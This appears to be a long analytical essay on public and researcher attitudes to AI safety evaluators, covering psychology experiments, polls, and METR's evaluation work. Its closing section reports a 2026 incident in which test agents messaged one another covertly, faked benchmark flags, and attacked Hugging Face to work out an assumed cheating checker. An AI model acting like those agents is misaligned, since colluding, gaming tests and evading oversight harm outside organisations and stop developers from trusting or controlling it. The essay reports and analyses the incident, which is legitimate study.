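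In one of the main studies, students read about a feminist who either took part in rallies or raised money by holding social events. They then read an article about the obstacles women face, supposedly written by her. Those who thought the author went to rallies saw her as more militant and eccentric, and said they were less likely to get involved in women's rights initiatives. Another study, of 140 Americans, had similar results with an environmentalist. Participants also did not want to associate with the militant environmentalist, which helped to explain why his arguments inspired them less.

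The description of the author changed how people responded to the argument, which is close to what an obstructionist label is supposed to do. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because even if the 140 people were split into only two groups, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 standard deviations or more. The researchers also measured the stereotype after people had read about the activist, so the order of cause and effect is partly uncertain.

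Bashir's team measured whether people would join in, but an evaluator mainly needs people to accept its findings. The result therefore bears more directly on recruiting evaluators. Someone worried about AI might still not apply for a job testing it if they expect their colleagues to be "doomers".

Other studies have found more favourable views of activists. In *Friends or foes?*, Kutlaca, van Zomeren and Epstude (2020) asked 145 politically inactive Dutch students about a fictional fellow student who had joined a protest against the government's education plans. On scales from 1 to 7, the students rated the protester at about 5.1 for morality and only 2.5 for selfishness. The 190 activists surveyed at the protest itself were harsher on a student who had sympathised but stayed away, rating that student's selfishness at about 4. Corral, in *Perceptions of environmentalists and environmental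 activists*, found generally positive stereotypes of environmental activists.

The Dutch protester was defending the interests of students, which may explain why students approved. The study also had no ordinary student for comparison, so protesting may still have lost the activist some goodwill. The study does show that people can know someone is an activist and still think well of them.

### Resenting the colleague who refuses

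People may react differently when the person objecting is a colleague who refuses to do something they have already done themselves. *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reported four studies of this. In one, described in *Do-gooder derogation* (2011), participants saw a line-up of burglary suspects in which the obvious culprit was the only African American. They then evaluated a supposed earlier participant who had either accused him or refused to choose, calling the task "offensive".

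People who had not done the task themselves preferred the one who refused, but those who had already accused the Black suspect disliked the person who refused. They seemed to expect him to look down on them, and the dislike disappeared when participants had first written about a trait or value important to them. Monin and colleagues concluded that people resent a refusal when it implies a reproach.

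However, two attempts to replicate this work, reported in 2015 and 2023, failed, according to FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*. *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) reports that the earlier attempt tested whether writing about a personal value made people kinder to the refuser. Only 55 of its 75 online participants were in the two groups that mattered, so it could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.75 or more. All of them had done the task, so the study did not test the difference between participants and onlookers, the finding that matters most for AI developers.

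*When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?* (Bolderdijk, Brouwer and Cornelissen, 2018) reports a Dutch experiment that did test that difference. The researchers recruited people through Facebook and told them about shops that sell groceries without packaging. They asked half of the participants to sign and share a petition for more such shops, and 84 per cent of those asked declined. Everyone then read about Tim, who had signed the petition either to help the environment or to save money.

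People who had declined the request rated the environmental Tim 4.4 out of 7 and the thrifty Tim 5.1 (d = 0.59). People who had never seen it preferred the environmental Tim, rating him 5.7 and the thrifty Tim 5.0 (d = 0.76). Those who had declined also felt less satisfied with themselves after reading about the environmental Tim.

The analysis covered 214 people and left out the 19 who had agreed to sign. This removed some of the people most likely to admire Tim from one side of the comparison, but it can't explain the whole result. If 16 per cent of the group had been signers and had all given the environmental Tim the highest rating, his average would have risen only to about 4.8. A more serious limit is that the experimenters told people who had declined that Tim, "in contrast to you", had signed, and colleagues at work don't always make the comparison so bluntly.

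Rank also affects how people judge an objector. *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?* (Wellman, Mayer and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments on reactions to people who object to something at work on moral grounds. In the most realistic one, 134 students each worked on a business case with three teammates simulated by a computer script. The case was about a company that wanted to sell handmade rugs, which come from an industry known for child labour. Near the end, either the team's leader or an ordinary member sent messages saying either that they had finished their part or that they refused to do it because of the child labour.

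The students then wrote feedback to that teammate, and two coders who did not know the hypothesis rated it from 1 (very positive) to 5 (very negative). Feedback to an ordinary member averaged 1.5 if they had done the work and 3.5 if they had refused. For a leader, the averages were 2.1 and 2.6. Refusing made the feedback more negative, with a Cohen's d of about 1.7 for the ordinary member and 0.4 for the leader. One student told the objector that deciding not to finish was "completely unacceptable" and "quite selfish".

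The students also had a financial reason to be angry, because each member of the team with the best report would win $50, and a teammate who refused to finish put that prize at risk. This makes the experiment a weaker test of moral resentment, but it also brings it closer to conditions at an AI company, where an employee who delays a release may cost colleagues money.

Wellman and colleagues found a similar pattern in an online experiment with 186 workers and a biased hiring task. Refusing made people at both ranks seem less warm, but it hurt those of low rank more. In their remaining study, 239 employees recalled a real incident of wrongdoing that they had not challenged, and described a co-worker who had either challenged it or kept quiet. They thought better of senior colleagues who objected than of those who kept quiet. Junior colleagues were judged more harshly for objecting, but only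 when the researchers adjusted for how well the employee and the co-worker had got on before.

Their explanation is that people expect leaders to speak up and juniors to comply, and dislike anyone who breaks these expectations. If this is right, a company could reduce the resentment by making it part of someone's job to object.

These experiments predict that safety staff will get a worse reception from their colleagues than from the public. An engineer who helped build a model has taken part in what the objector criticises, often has money at stake, and may expect the objector to think less of them. Most members of the public are in none of these positions and lose nothing by admiring the objector. People who use AI every day or have invested in it may be in between.

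An outside evaluator should provoke less resentment than a junior employee who makes the same complaint, because people expect an evaluator to look for faults. The evaluator's wording may also matter. Reporting that a model helped with a cyberattack in three out of ten trials is a much milder reproach to the engineers than telling them that no decent person would build it.

People can also dislike someone without disbelieving them. In *Too Good to be Liked?* (Boileau, Grüning and Bless, 2021), 253 people, nearly all of them students, read a newspaper article about "Lisa", who was either an ordinary student or one who spent her free time helping disabled people and disadvantaged children. When participants knew they would have to rate themselves next, they liked the helpful Lisa less, rating her 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 7.2 for the ordinary Lisa. When they didn't know, the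 gap was small and could have been chance. In both cases, they rated the helpful Lisa as more competent. In a follow-up with 147 people, the dislike was strongest when Lisa had put herself forward for the article, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

So colleagues could find a safety researcher insufferable and still trust the research, but that trust might not keep the researcher from leaving.

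### What scientists lose by taking sides

Being credible matters more to an overseer than being liked, and several experiments have measured how credible people find climate scientists who campaign. In the most thorough, *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), each participant saw short profiles of two environmental scientists, only one of whom was an activist.

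In the first study, 491 Americans compared a scientist who went to rallies and wrote to politicians with one who gave interviews and explained research to the public. In the second, a nationally representative sample of 636 Americans compared a scientist arrested for blocking freight trains with one who taught and organised lectures. The table gives the effect of activism as Cohen's d. A dash means the study did not include that measure.

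| What people rated | Rallies and letters | Arrest for blocking trains |
|---|---|---|
| Competence or expertise | 0.15 lower | 0.63 lower |
| Hypocrisy | 0.10 higher | 0.52 higher |
| Credibility of the scientist's findings | – | 0.54 lower |
| Agreement with the scientist's message | No clear change | – |
| Trust in others in the same field | – | 0.25 lower |
| Own intention to act | – | 0.23 lower |

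Going to rallies did little harm to the scientist's credibility, and people agreed with the message about as much as before. Getting arrested did much more harm, although the arrested scientist's findings still scored 6.7 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 8.2 for the lecturer's. Credibility fell more among people with little trust in science and less among those on the left. Arrest lowered it by 1.8 points among participants who did not consider themselves activists and by 0.8 among those who did.

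The profiles differed in more than activism. In the study of rallies, the scientist who gave interviews claimed to speak "as a neutral expert", while the activist saw no strong divide between research and politics. Some of the loss may therefore have come from giving up a claim to neutrality. An evaluator who keeps opinions about AI policy out of test reports can still claim to be neutral.

One scientist's arrest made people trust other scientists working on the same problem a little less. A word like "doomer" makes it easier for people to treat AI evaluators and protesters as one field, so evaluators who never campaign could lose trust because of something a protester did.

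An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed a nationally representative sample of American adults a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. The post made one of six statements, ranging from plain information to support for a particular policy. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reports that five of the six did not harm the credibility of the scientist or his colleagues. dana1981 (2017), in *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" for certain forms of advocacy.

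The exception was a call to build more nuclear power plants, which did reduce credibility. An equally specific call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants did not, so the loss of credibility seems to have come from the particular policy rather than from having an opinion about policy at all. Thürmer and colleagues mention another experiment that fits this, in which climate scientists gained credibility by suggesting education campaigns but lost that gain when they recommended regulation.

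Kotcher's result and the small effect of rallies can both be right. Kotcher had about 1,200 participants, roughly 200 per statement, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.3 but not one of 0.15. Thürmer's participants each judged both scientists, which makes small differences easier to detect and may also exaggerate them by inviting comparison.

The experiments suggest that scientists can call for action, at least in moderate terms, with little or no damage to their reputations. That may surprise scientists. Kotcher told Eos that the culture of science puts a lot of pressure on them to avoid anything that looks like advocacy. If AI researchers feel the same pressure, some may be keeping quiet because they overestimate how much speaking up would hurt their reputations.

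### Bad news and false alarms

Overseers who never campaign still have to tell people things they don't want to hear. In 2019 Leslie John, Hayley Blunden and Heidi Liu published 11 experiments on what happens to people who deliver bad news. In one, participants learned the result of a random draw from someone who had no influence over it. The losers found the messenger less likeable than the winners did. They did not dislike a bystander in the same way, so the bad news did not simply make them dislike everyone.

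People disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected, and those who disliked the messenger more also tended to suspect bad motives. The dislike weakened when the researchers made it clear that the messenger meant well. John and colleagues suggest that people look for someone to blame for bad luck because they want to make sense of it.

This could be one reason overseers are accused of having hidden motives. When an evaluator tells a developer a week before launch that a model has failed a test, the developer gets unexpected bad news from an outsider. The experiments suggest that evaluators should explain their purpose before they have problems to report, and raise any problems early. But the experiments measured how much people liked the messenger, and people can follow advice from someone they dislike.

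Even a good evaluator's warnings will often seem like false alarms, as in the earlier worked example. In his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments in which he threatened volunteers with an electric shock and then called it off. When he repeated the threat, they showed weaker physical signs of fear.

Besides feeling fear, people who hear a warning have to decide what to do. In 2015 Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of a series of imaginary winter nights. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt on nights that turned out not to freeze.

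People made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low, which fits the cost-loss rule. Lowering the rate slightly did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice. Telling them the probability of a freeze made them follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

Like a weather forecaster, an evaluator could report a 5 per cent chance of serious harm instead of calling a model dangerous. But unlike the forecaster, the evaluator would have no record of past AI catastrophes to base the number on.

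Studies of real warnings disagree about how much false alarms matter. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. But in a 2019 study by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, which surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents said they would take shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

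Neither study was an experiment, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as how many people live in mobile homes. Still, the findings make it hard to believe that a few false alarms would ruin a forecaster's credibility. Tornado forecasters have an advantage over AI evaluators because most people have seen pictures of tornado damage.

### A warning from executives and a story about an incident

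The American research firm Engagious has tested something similar with AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and in August, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a message to show their reaction.

The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the change had "a sizable persuasive effect", and warnings about the risks no longer seemed like fearmongering.

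This fits the idea that warnings look like obstruction partly because people can't see the harm the warnings are meant to prevent. It is also encouraging for evaluators, whose work is largely finding and documenting incidents. Conservatives were readier to accept specific measures, such as government tests of AI systems, than "more regulation" in general, and an evaluator can make specific requests more easily than a campaigner for a halt can. But one liberal woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?", so support for testing did not mean trust in whoever does it.

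The evidence is thin. Engagious does not say how many people took part or report any ratings, and focus groups are usually too small to represent the public. The August script also included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that AI is dehumanising. The main change both removed the executives and added an incident. Conservatives may have distrusted the executives' motives, or they may just have wanted an example.

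The firm that ran the test also had an interest in the result, because it was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules. It does not name a client. It tested the safety script against an optimistic one and concluded that the optimistic script contained many weak arguments, but more skilled advocates of AI might have written a stronger one.

None of the experiments described here tested the obstructionist label on an AI overseer. A direct test would give all participants the same report from an evaluator, tell a randomly chosen half that critics call the evaluator a doomer outfit, and ask everyone whether a developer should act on the findings. Researchers could also tell a third group that the evaluator is too close to the industry, to compare the effect of that charge with the effect of the label. If the label did as little damage as attending rallies did to a scientist's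 perceived competence, they would need about 700 people in each group to detect it reliably.

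## What surveys find about the public and AI researchers

Most Americans say they want precaution with AI, even if it means slower development. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent of adults supported making AI companies "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. Seventy-four per cent said they had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 people between 24 and 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

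The question mentions delay, so anyone who sees safety standards mainly as a way to block progress could easily have objected, and fewer than one in ten did. But respondents weren't told how long the delay would be or what people would have to do without, which made it easy to accept.

The poll's interviews began ten days after President Trump called AI risk a hoax. Even so, 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A single poll can't show whether his posts changed anyone's mind.

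### Too fast, too little

In the same week, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research questioned 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Among Republicans, whose president opposes a slowdown, 54 per cent said it was developing too quickly.

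The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania had asked about regulation before the September dispute. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two rounds of a survey, with 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. Respondents said whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount to regulate" AI. The share answering "too little" rose from 65 to 68 per cent, a change small enough to be chance, and "too much" stayed at 8 per cent. The survey could detect a real change in opinion, since opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 per cent over the same months, but it found none on regulation.

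Annenberg found little sign that people who use AI a lot resent attempts to restrain it, though the experiments on moral objectors gave some reason to expect that they would. In the summer round, 63 per cent of those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month said the government had done too little, and only 6 per cent said too much. Among people who had not used it at all, the figures were 71 and 13 per cent.

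Opponents of a slowdown most often warn about competition with China, and the polls on this point are harder to interpret. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 69 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents agreed that staying ahead of China was important, while 81 per cent put safety before innovation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that slightly less than half of AP-NORC's respondents rated competing with China as extremely or very important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Neither poll made people choose between safety and beating China.

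*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The share preferring rapid development was about twice the share who opposed safety standards in the Quinnipiac poll. The questions and samples differ, but mentioning a specific drawback, such as falling behind China, probably does reduce support for precaution, although a large majority in the Fox News poll still favoured it.

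### How the question moves the answer

Some of the most detailed polls come from organisations that want AI regulated. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute describes its work as independent research, but its polls are also used to campaign for legislation. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, on the institute's website, an official of the AI Policy Network refers to "our polling" and says it shows that "we need AI legislation now".

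The June poll is useful because it put the same policy up against different alternatives:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

In this poll, 63 per cent of voters chose a temporary ban, lasting until research proved the systems safe, when the alternative was no rules, but only 21 per cent chose it when the alternative was some rules. Campaigners for a ban and their opponents could therefore each truthfully cite the poll in their favour. Support for banning local data centres similarly fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with safety rules instead of one without them.

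The descriptions of the options also matter. The first option offered standards that would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control. The second offered no regulation and left users responsible for anything illegal. Few people would choose the second after reading the first. The institute points out that the polling firm YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. That is reassuring about the institute's use of online volunteers, but YouGov used identical wording, so any bias in the questions would have affected both polls.

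The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. It offered "not sure" as an answer, and most of its questions set oversight against a rival policy. Quinnipiac, a university with no stake in AI legislation, found higher support, 86 per cent, for independent standards. So a sponsor's interest doesn't always inflate the numbers, and the form of the question can matter more.

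The campaign group Demand Progress used more obviously leading wording in its September 2025 poll of 2,000 adults, published as *AI Safety Toplines* (2025). The poll asked whether AI could be used dangerously, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Sixty-three per cent said yes, which is not surprising, since the question asked only whether this was possible. The next question listed is whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, so anyone who answered in that order had just been asked about nuclear weapons.

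People also tend to agree with proposals that a pollster reads out one at a time. In autumn 2025, the research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proved safe. Among people who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

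### When people have to choose

An experiment can avoid part of this problem by making people choose between whole packages. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each about workplaces, policing and warfare. Each proposal randomly combined an aim (strengthening "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"), a rule-maker (governments or technology firms) and a scope (national or international). Before each set of three pairs, participants read about the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

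Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation, winning about 56 per cent of the time rather than 44. The preference was stronger than this gap, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same aim and the aim could not decide the winner. In the remaining 57 per cent, the gap was about 21 points (12 ÷ 0.57), so safety won by roughly 60 to 40.

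That is a clear majority, but much smaller than the 86 per cent who told Quinnipiac they would accept slower development. Part of the difference comes from the method. People who click at random pull the result towards 50 per cent, and Lundgren and Tallberg's main analysis kept respondents who had failed a demanding attention test. Other respondents may have chosen a proposal for its author or international reach. The experiment also covers countries where safety mattered less to respondents than in the United States. In India the preference for safety was modest, and in China it could have been due to chance.

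The experiment tests which goal people prefer, but not how much they would give up for it. The proposals didn't mention lost jobs or delayed medicines, and all of them were forms of regulation, so participants could not choose to leave AI unregulated. Still, the charge of obstruction relies on people valuing innovation above safety when the two compete, and most participants did not.

The results also suggest who might be more receptive to that rhetoric. Political ideology made no difference to the choice between safety and innovation, but people who saw AI as less risky had a weaker preference for safety. So did elites, whom Lundgren and Tallberg defined as people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job. Company managers and senior officials mostly belong to this group, and overseers need their cooperation more than the average voter's. But elites also had a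 stronger preference than other people for rules written by governments rather than technology firms.

Trust in companies may also affect support for regulation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 American survey and found that people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions, while people who trusted the government were more inclined to. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear link between either kind of trust and support for regulation. The results may differ because Bullock and colleagues asked about slowdowns and bans, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", which is much easier to agree with.

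### What AI researchers think

Overseers also need the respect of AI researchers, who can judge their methods and may one day work for them. Two surveys carried out in 2024 seem to have opposite results on how worried these researchers are.

The larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), comes from University College London. The team emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers on a large online archive since 2020, and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent of the number invited. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4 per cent named existential risk. Larger shares named malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent). Only 9 per cent thought that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

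The other survey is part of a series led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, an organisation that focuses on existential risk. Grace's team questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Alexander reports that more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

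The two results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The London question allowed only one worry, so it did not record anyone's second. Related concerns about alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment were counted separately and add up to another 8.6 per cent. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12 per cent, since one answer could fall into several categories. But it would then be fair to combine the various kinds of bad or careless use too, and those came to nearly 25 per cent.

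Grace's question has the opposite weakness, because researchers must give a number that many of them may never have thought about, without being told how the catastrophe would happen. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one participant in an earlier round, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who regretted taking part and called the extinction questions "baseless speculation". Grace replied that at least one survey should establish whether most AI researchers think the risk is a concern.

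Question wording affects researchers' answers as well as the public's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in the 2023 round, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

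Many AI researchers expect AI to do more good than harm, but also think it carries a serious chance of catastrophe and want more work on safety. "Doomer" is a poor label for them because it reflects only their estimates of the risk. Someone looking at the benefits they expect could call them enthusiasts.

Both teams had a view of the subject beforehand. AI Impacts was interested in extinction, while O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3 per cent as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on "long-term, speculative risks". Both surveys also depended on who chose to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It put a question adapted from Grace's to people at a Harvard talk on the subject, and their median estimate before the talk was about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among researchers in 2023. An invitation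 that doesn't mention extinction should attract a more typical group than a talk about it, but neither survey can rule out some such selection.

Company researchers may see AI differently from academics. In the London survey, company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found academics more sceptical than company researchers that AI would improve explosively. Of the 25 leading researchers they interviewed in August and September 2025, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Twenty-five interviews can't establish what the whole field thinks, but they show that this concern is common among prominent people inside the companies.

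The two large surveys also predate the break-outs from test environments in the summer of 2026 and most of the recent growth in what AI can do. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If that is true of the field as a whole, most AI researchers now support a demand that researchers once avoided for fear of sounding like Luddites.

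### What voters did in November

People can support precaution in a survey and then vote on other issues, as they seem to do with disaster preparedness. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, were a test of this. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties had campaigned on jobs lost to AI, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

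The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the election and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's groups had plenty of money, so the obstructionist message did not fail for lack of funds. But in such a one-sided election, a group's record depends heavily on which party's candidates it supported, and a candidate can win despite an unpopular position on AI.

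Voters had a more direct say on data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that they sided against the industry almost everywhere. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states to restrict construction, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These voters did want to block construction, and they were willing to give up whatever jobs and tax revenue it would have brought. However, opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so their votes don't show support for testing AI models.

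Candidates who favour safety rules could still win elections despite being called enemies of progress. But many of the 86 per cent who support independent standards rank the issue well below the cost of living. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only 23 per cent preferred the Democrats on the issue, so few voters can have chosen a party for its AI policy. Politicians who ignore public support for safety standards probably risk little for now.

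### Few questions about the people who check

Almost all of these questions concern rules, the speed of development or company leaders. In November 2026, for example, YouGov asked Americans, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* None of the polls included that question about METR or the American government's testing centre. Quinnipiac's question about "independent safety standards" does not specify who would write them or check that companies meet them. Lundgren and Tallberg did vary who writes the rules, but the only options they offered were governments and technology firms.

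In a Gallup survey, 72 per cent of Americans said that independent experts should test the safety of AI systems before release. Respondents agreed less about who should make the rules, with 54 per cent choosing the government, 53 per cent wanting companies to agree on a shared set, and 16 per cent willing to let each company write its own. The support for independent testing is encouraging for evaluators, but "independent experts" is an attractive phrase, and people may have imagined university professors rather than a small nonprofit whose access depends on the company it is testing.

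In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the sources people trusted most for guidance on AI safety were university researchers and international bodies. AI researchers at nonprofits, the category closest to many evaluators, were also among the most trusted. One in five people trusted nobody, and this rose to 30 per cent among those very concerned about the long-term effects of AI. Worry about AI therefore does not seem to guarantee trust in the people who check it.

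For evaluators, being accused of capture by AI developers looks more dangerous with the public than being called obstructionists. The shares of Americans who oppose safety standards, think the government has regulated too much or want AI to develop faster are each only 8 or 9 per cent, while 74 per cent distrust the leaders of AI companies. An evaluator who moves closer to a developer to seem reasonable could attract some of that distrust.

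The day before Quinnipiac published its results, Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to police themselves instead of facing new federal rules. According to Claims Journal, the voluntary measures include safety assessments by third parties. The polls suggest that most Americans would welcome such assessments, but they do not show whether people would consider an assessor independent if the company had chosen it.

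## The dispute over METR and other outside evaluators

American AI companies that use an outside assessor often choose METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 35 employees. METR started inside the Alignment Research Center, founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and became a separate organisation in 2023.

METR's best-known work measures AI models by how long the tasks they can finish would take a skilled person. METR also reviews the risk reports that companies write about themselves and collects cases of models acting against their developers' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens of such cases in its Frontier Risk Report. It wants companies to log every case and look for the causes of the worst ones.

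Donors pay for METR's evaluations. METR takes no money from AI companies for them, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), but it does accept access and free tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies charge for the use of their models.

METR used to resist being called an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight". It described its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and said its priority was to develop methods anyone could use. Since then, companies have given it a much larger role.

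### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) problems from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a string of data proving it had got in. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of the agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. About 700 agents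 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to fool.

OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says it engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, on a separate assessment of how the models behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. METR charged nothing and used about $400,000 worth of free credits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

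The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's account of the hack with METR's in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). OpenAI's report disappointed him because it mostly confirmed what people already knew and had little self-reflection. He learned far more about what the agents were doing and why from the account by METR, an outside evaluator.

The terms of the visit also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, so METR could explain what the agents had done but could not judge the people who ran the test or the fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

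In a footnote, METR admits, as few auditors would, that its staff knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive claims. The footnote is some of the best evidence in the dispute because it shows that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften a report without any threat from the company.

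### From visitors to embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, and named METR as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He called this the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down.

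Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case for embedded evaluators. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo evaluates models for deceptive behaviour and hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but the timing of the attack supports it.

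Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture. By then METR had been studying for two months whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study involved the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and about 15 interviews. The staff time amounts to roughly half a year's work for one person, at a company with thousands of employees.

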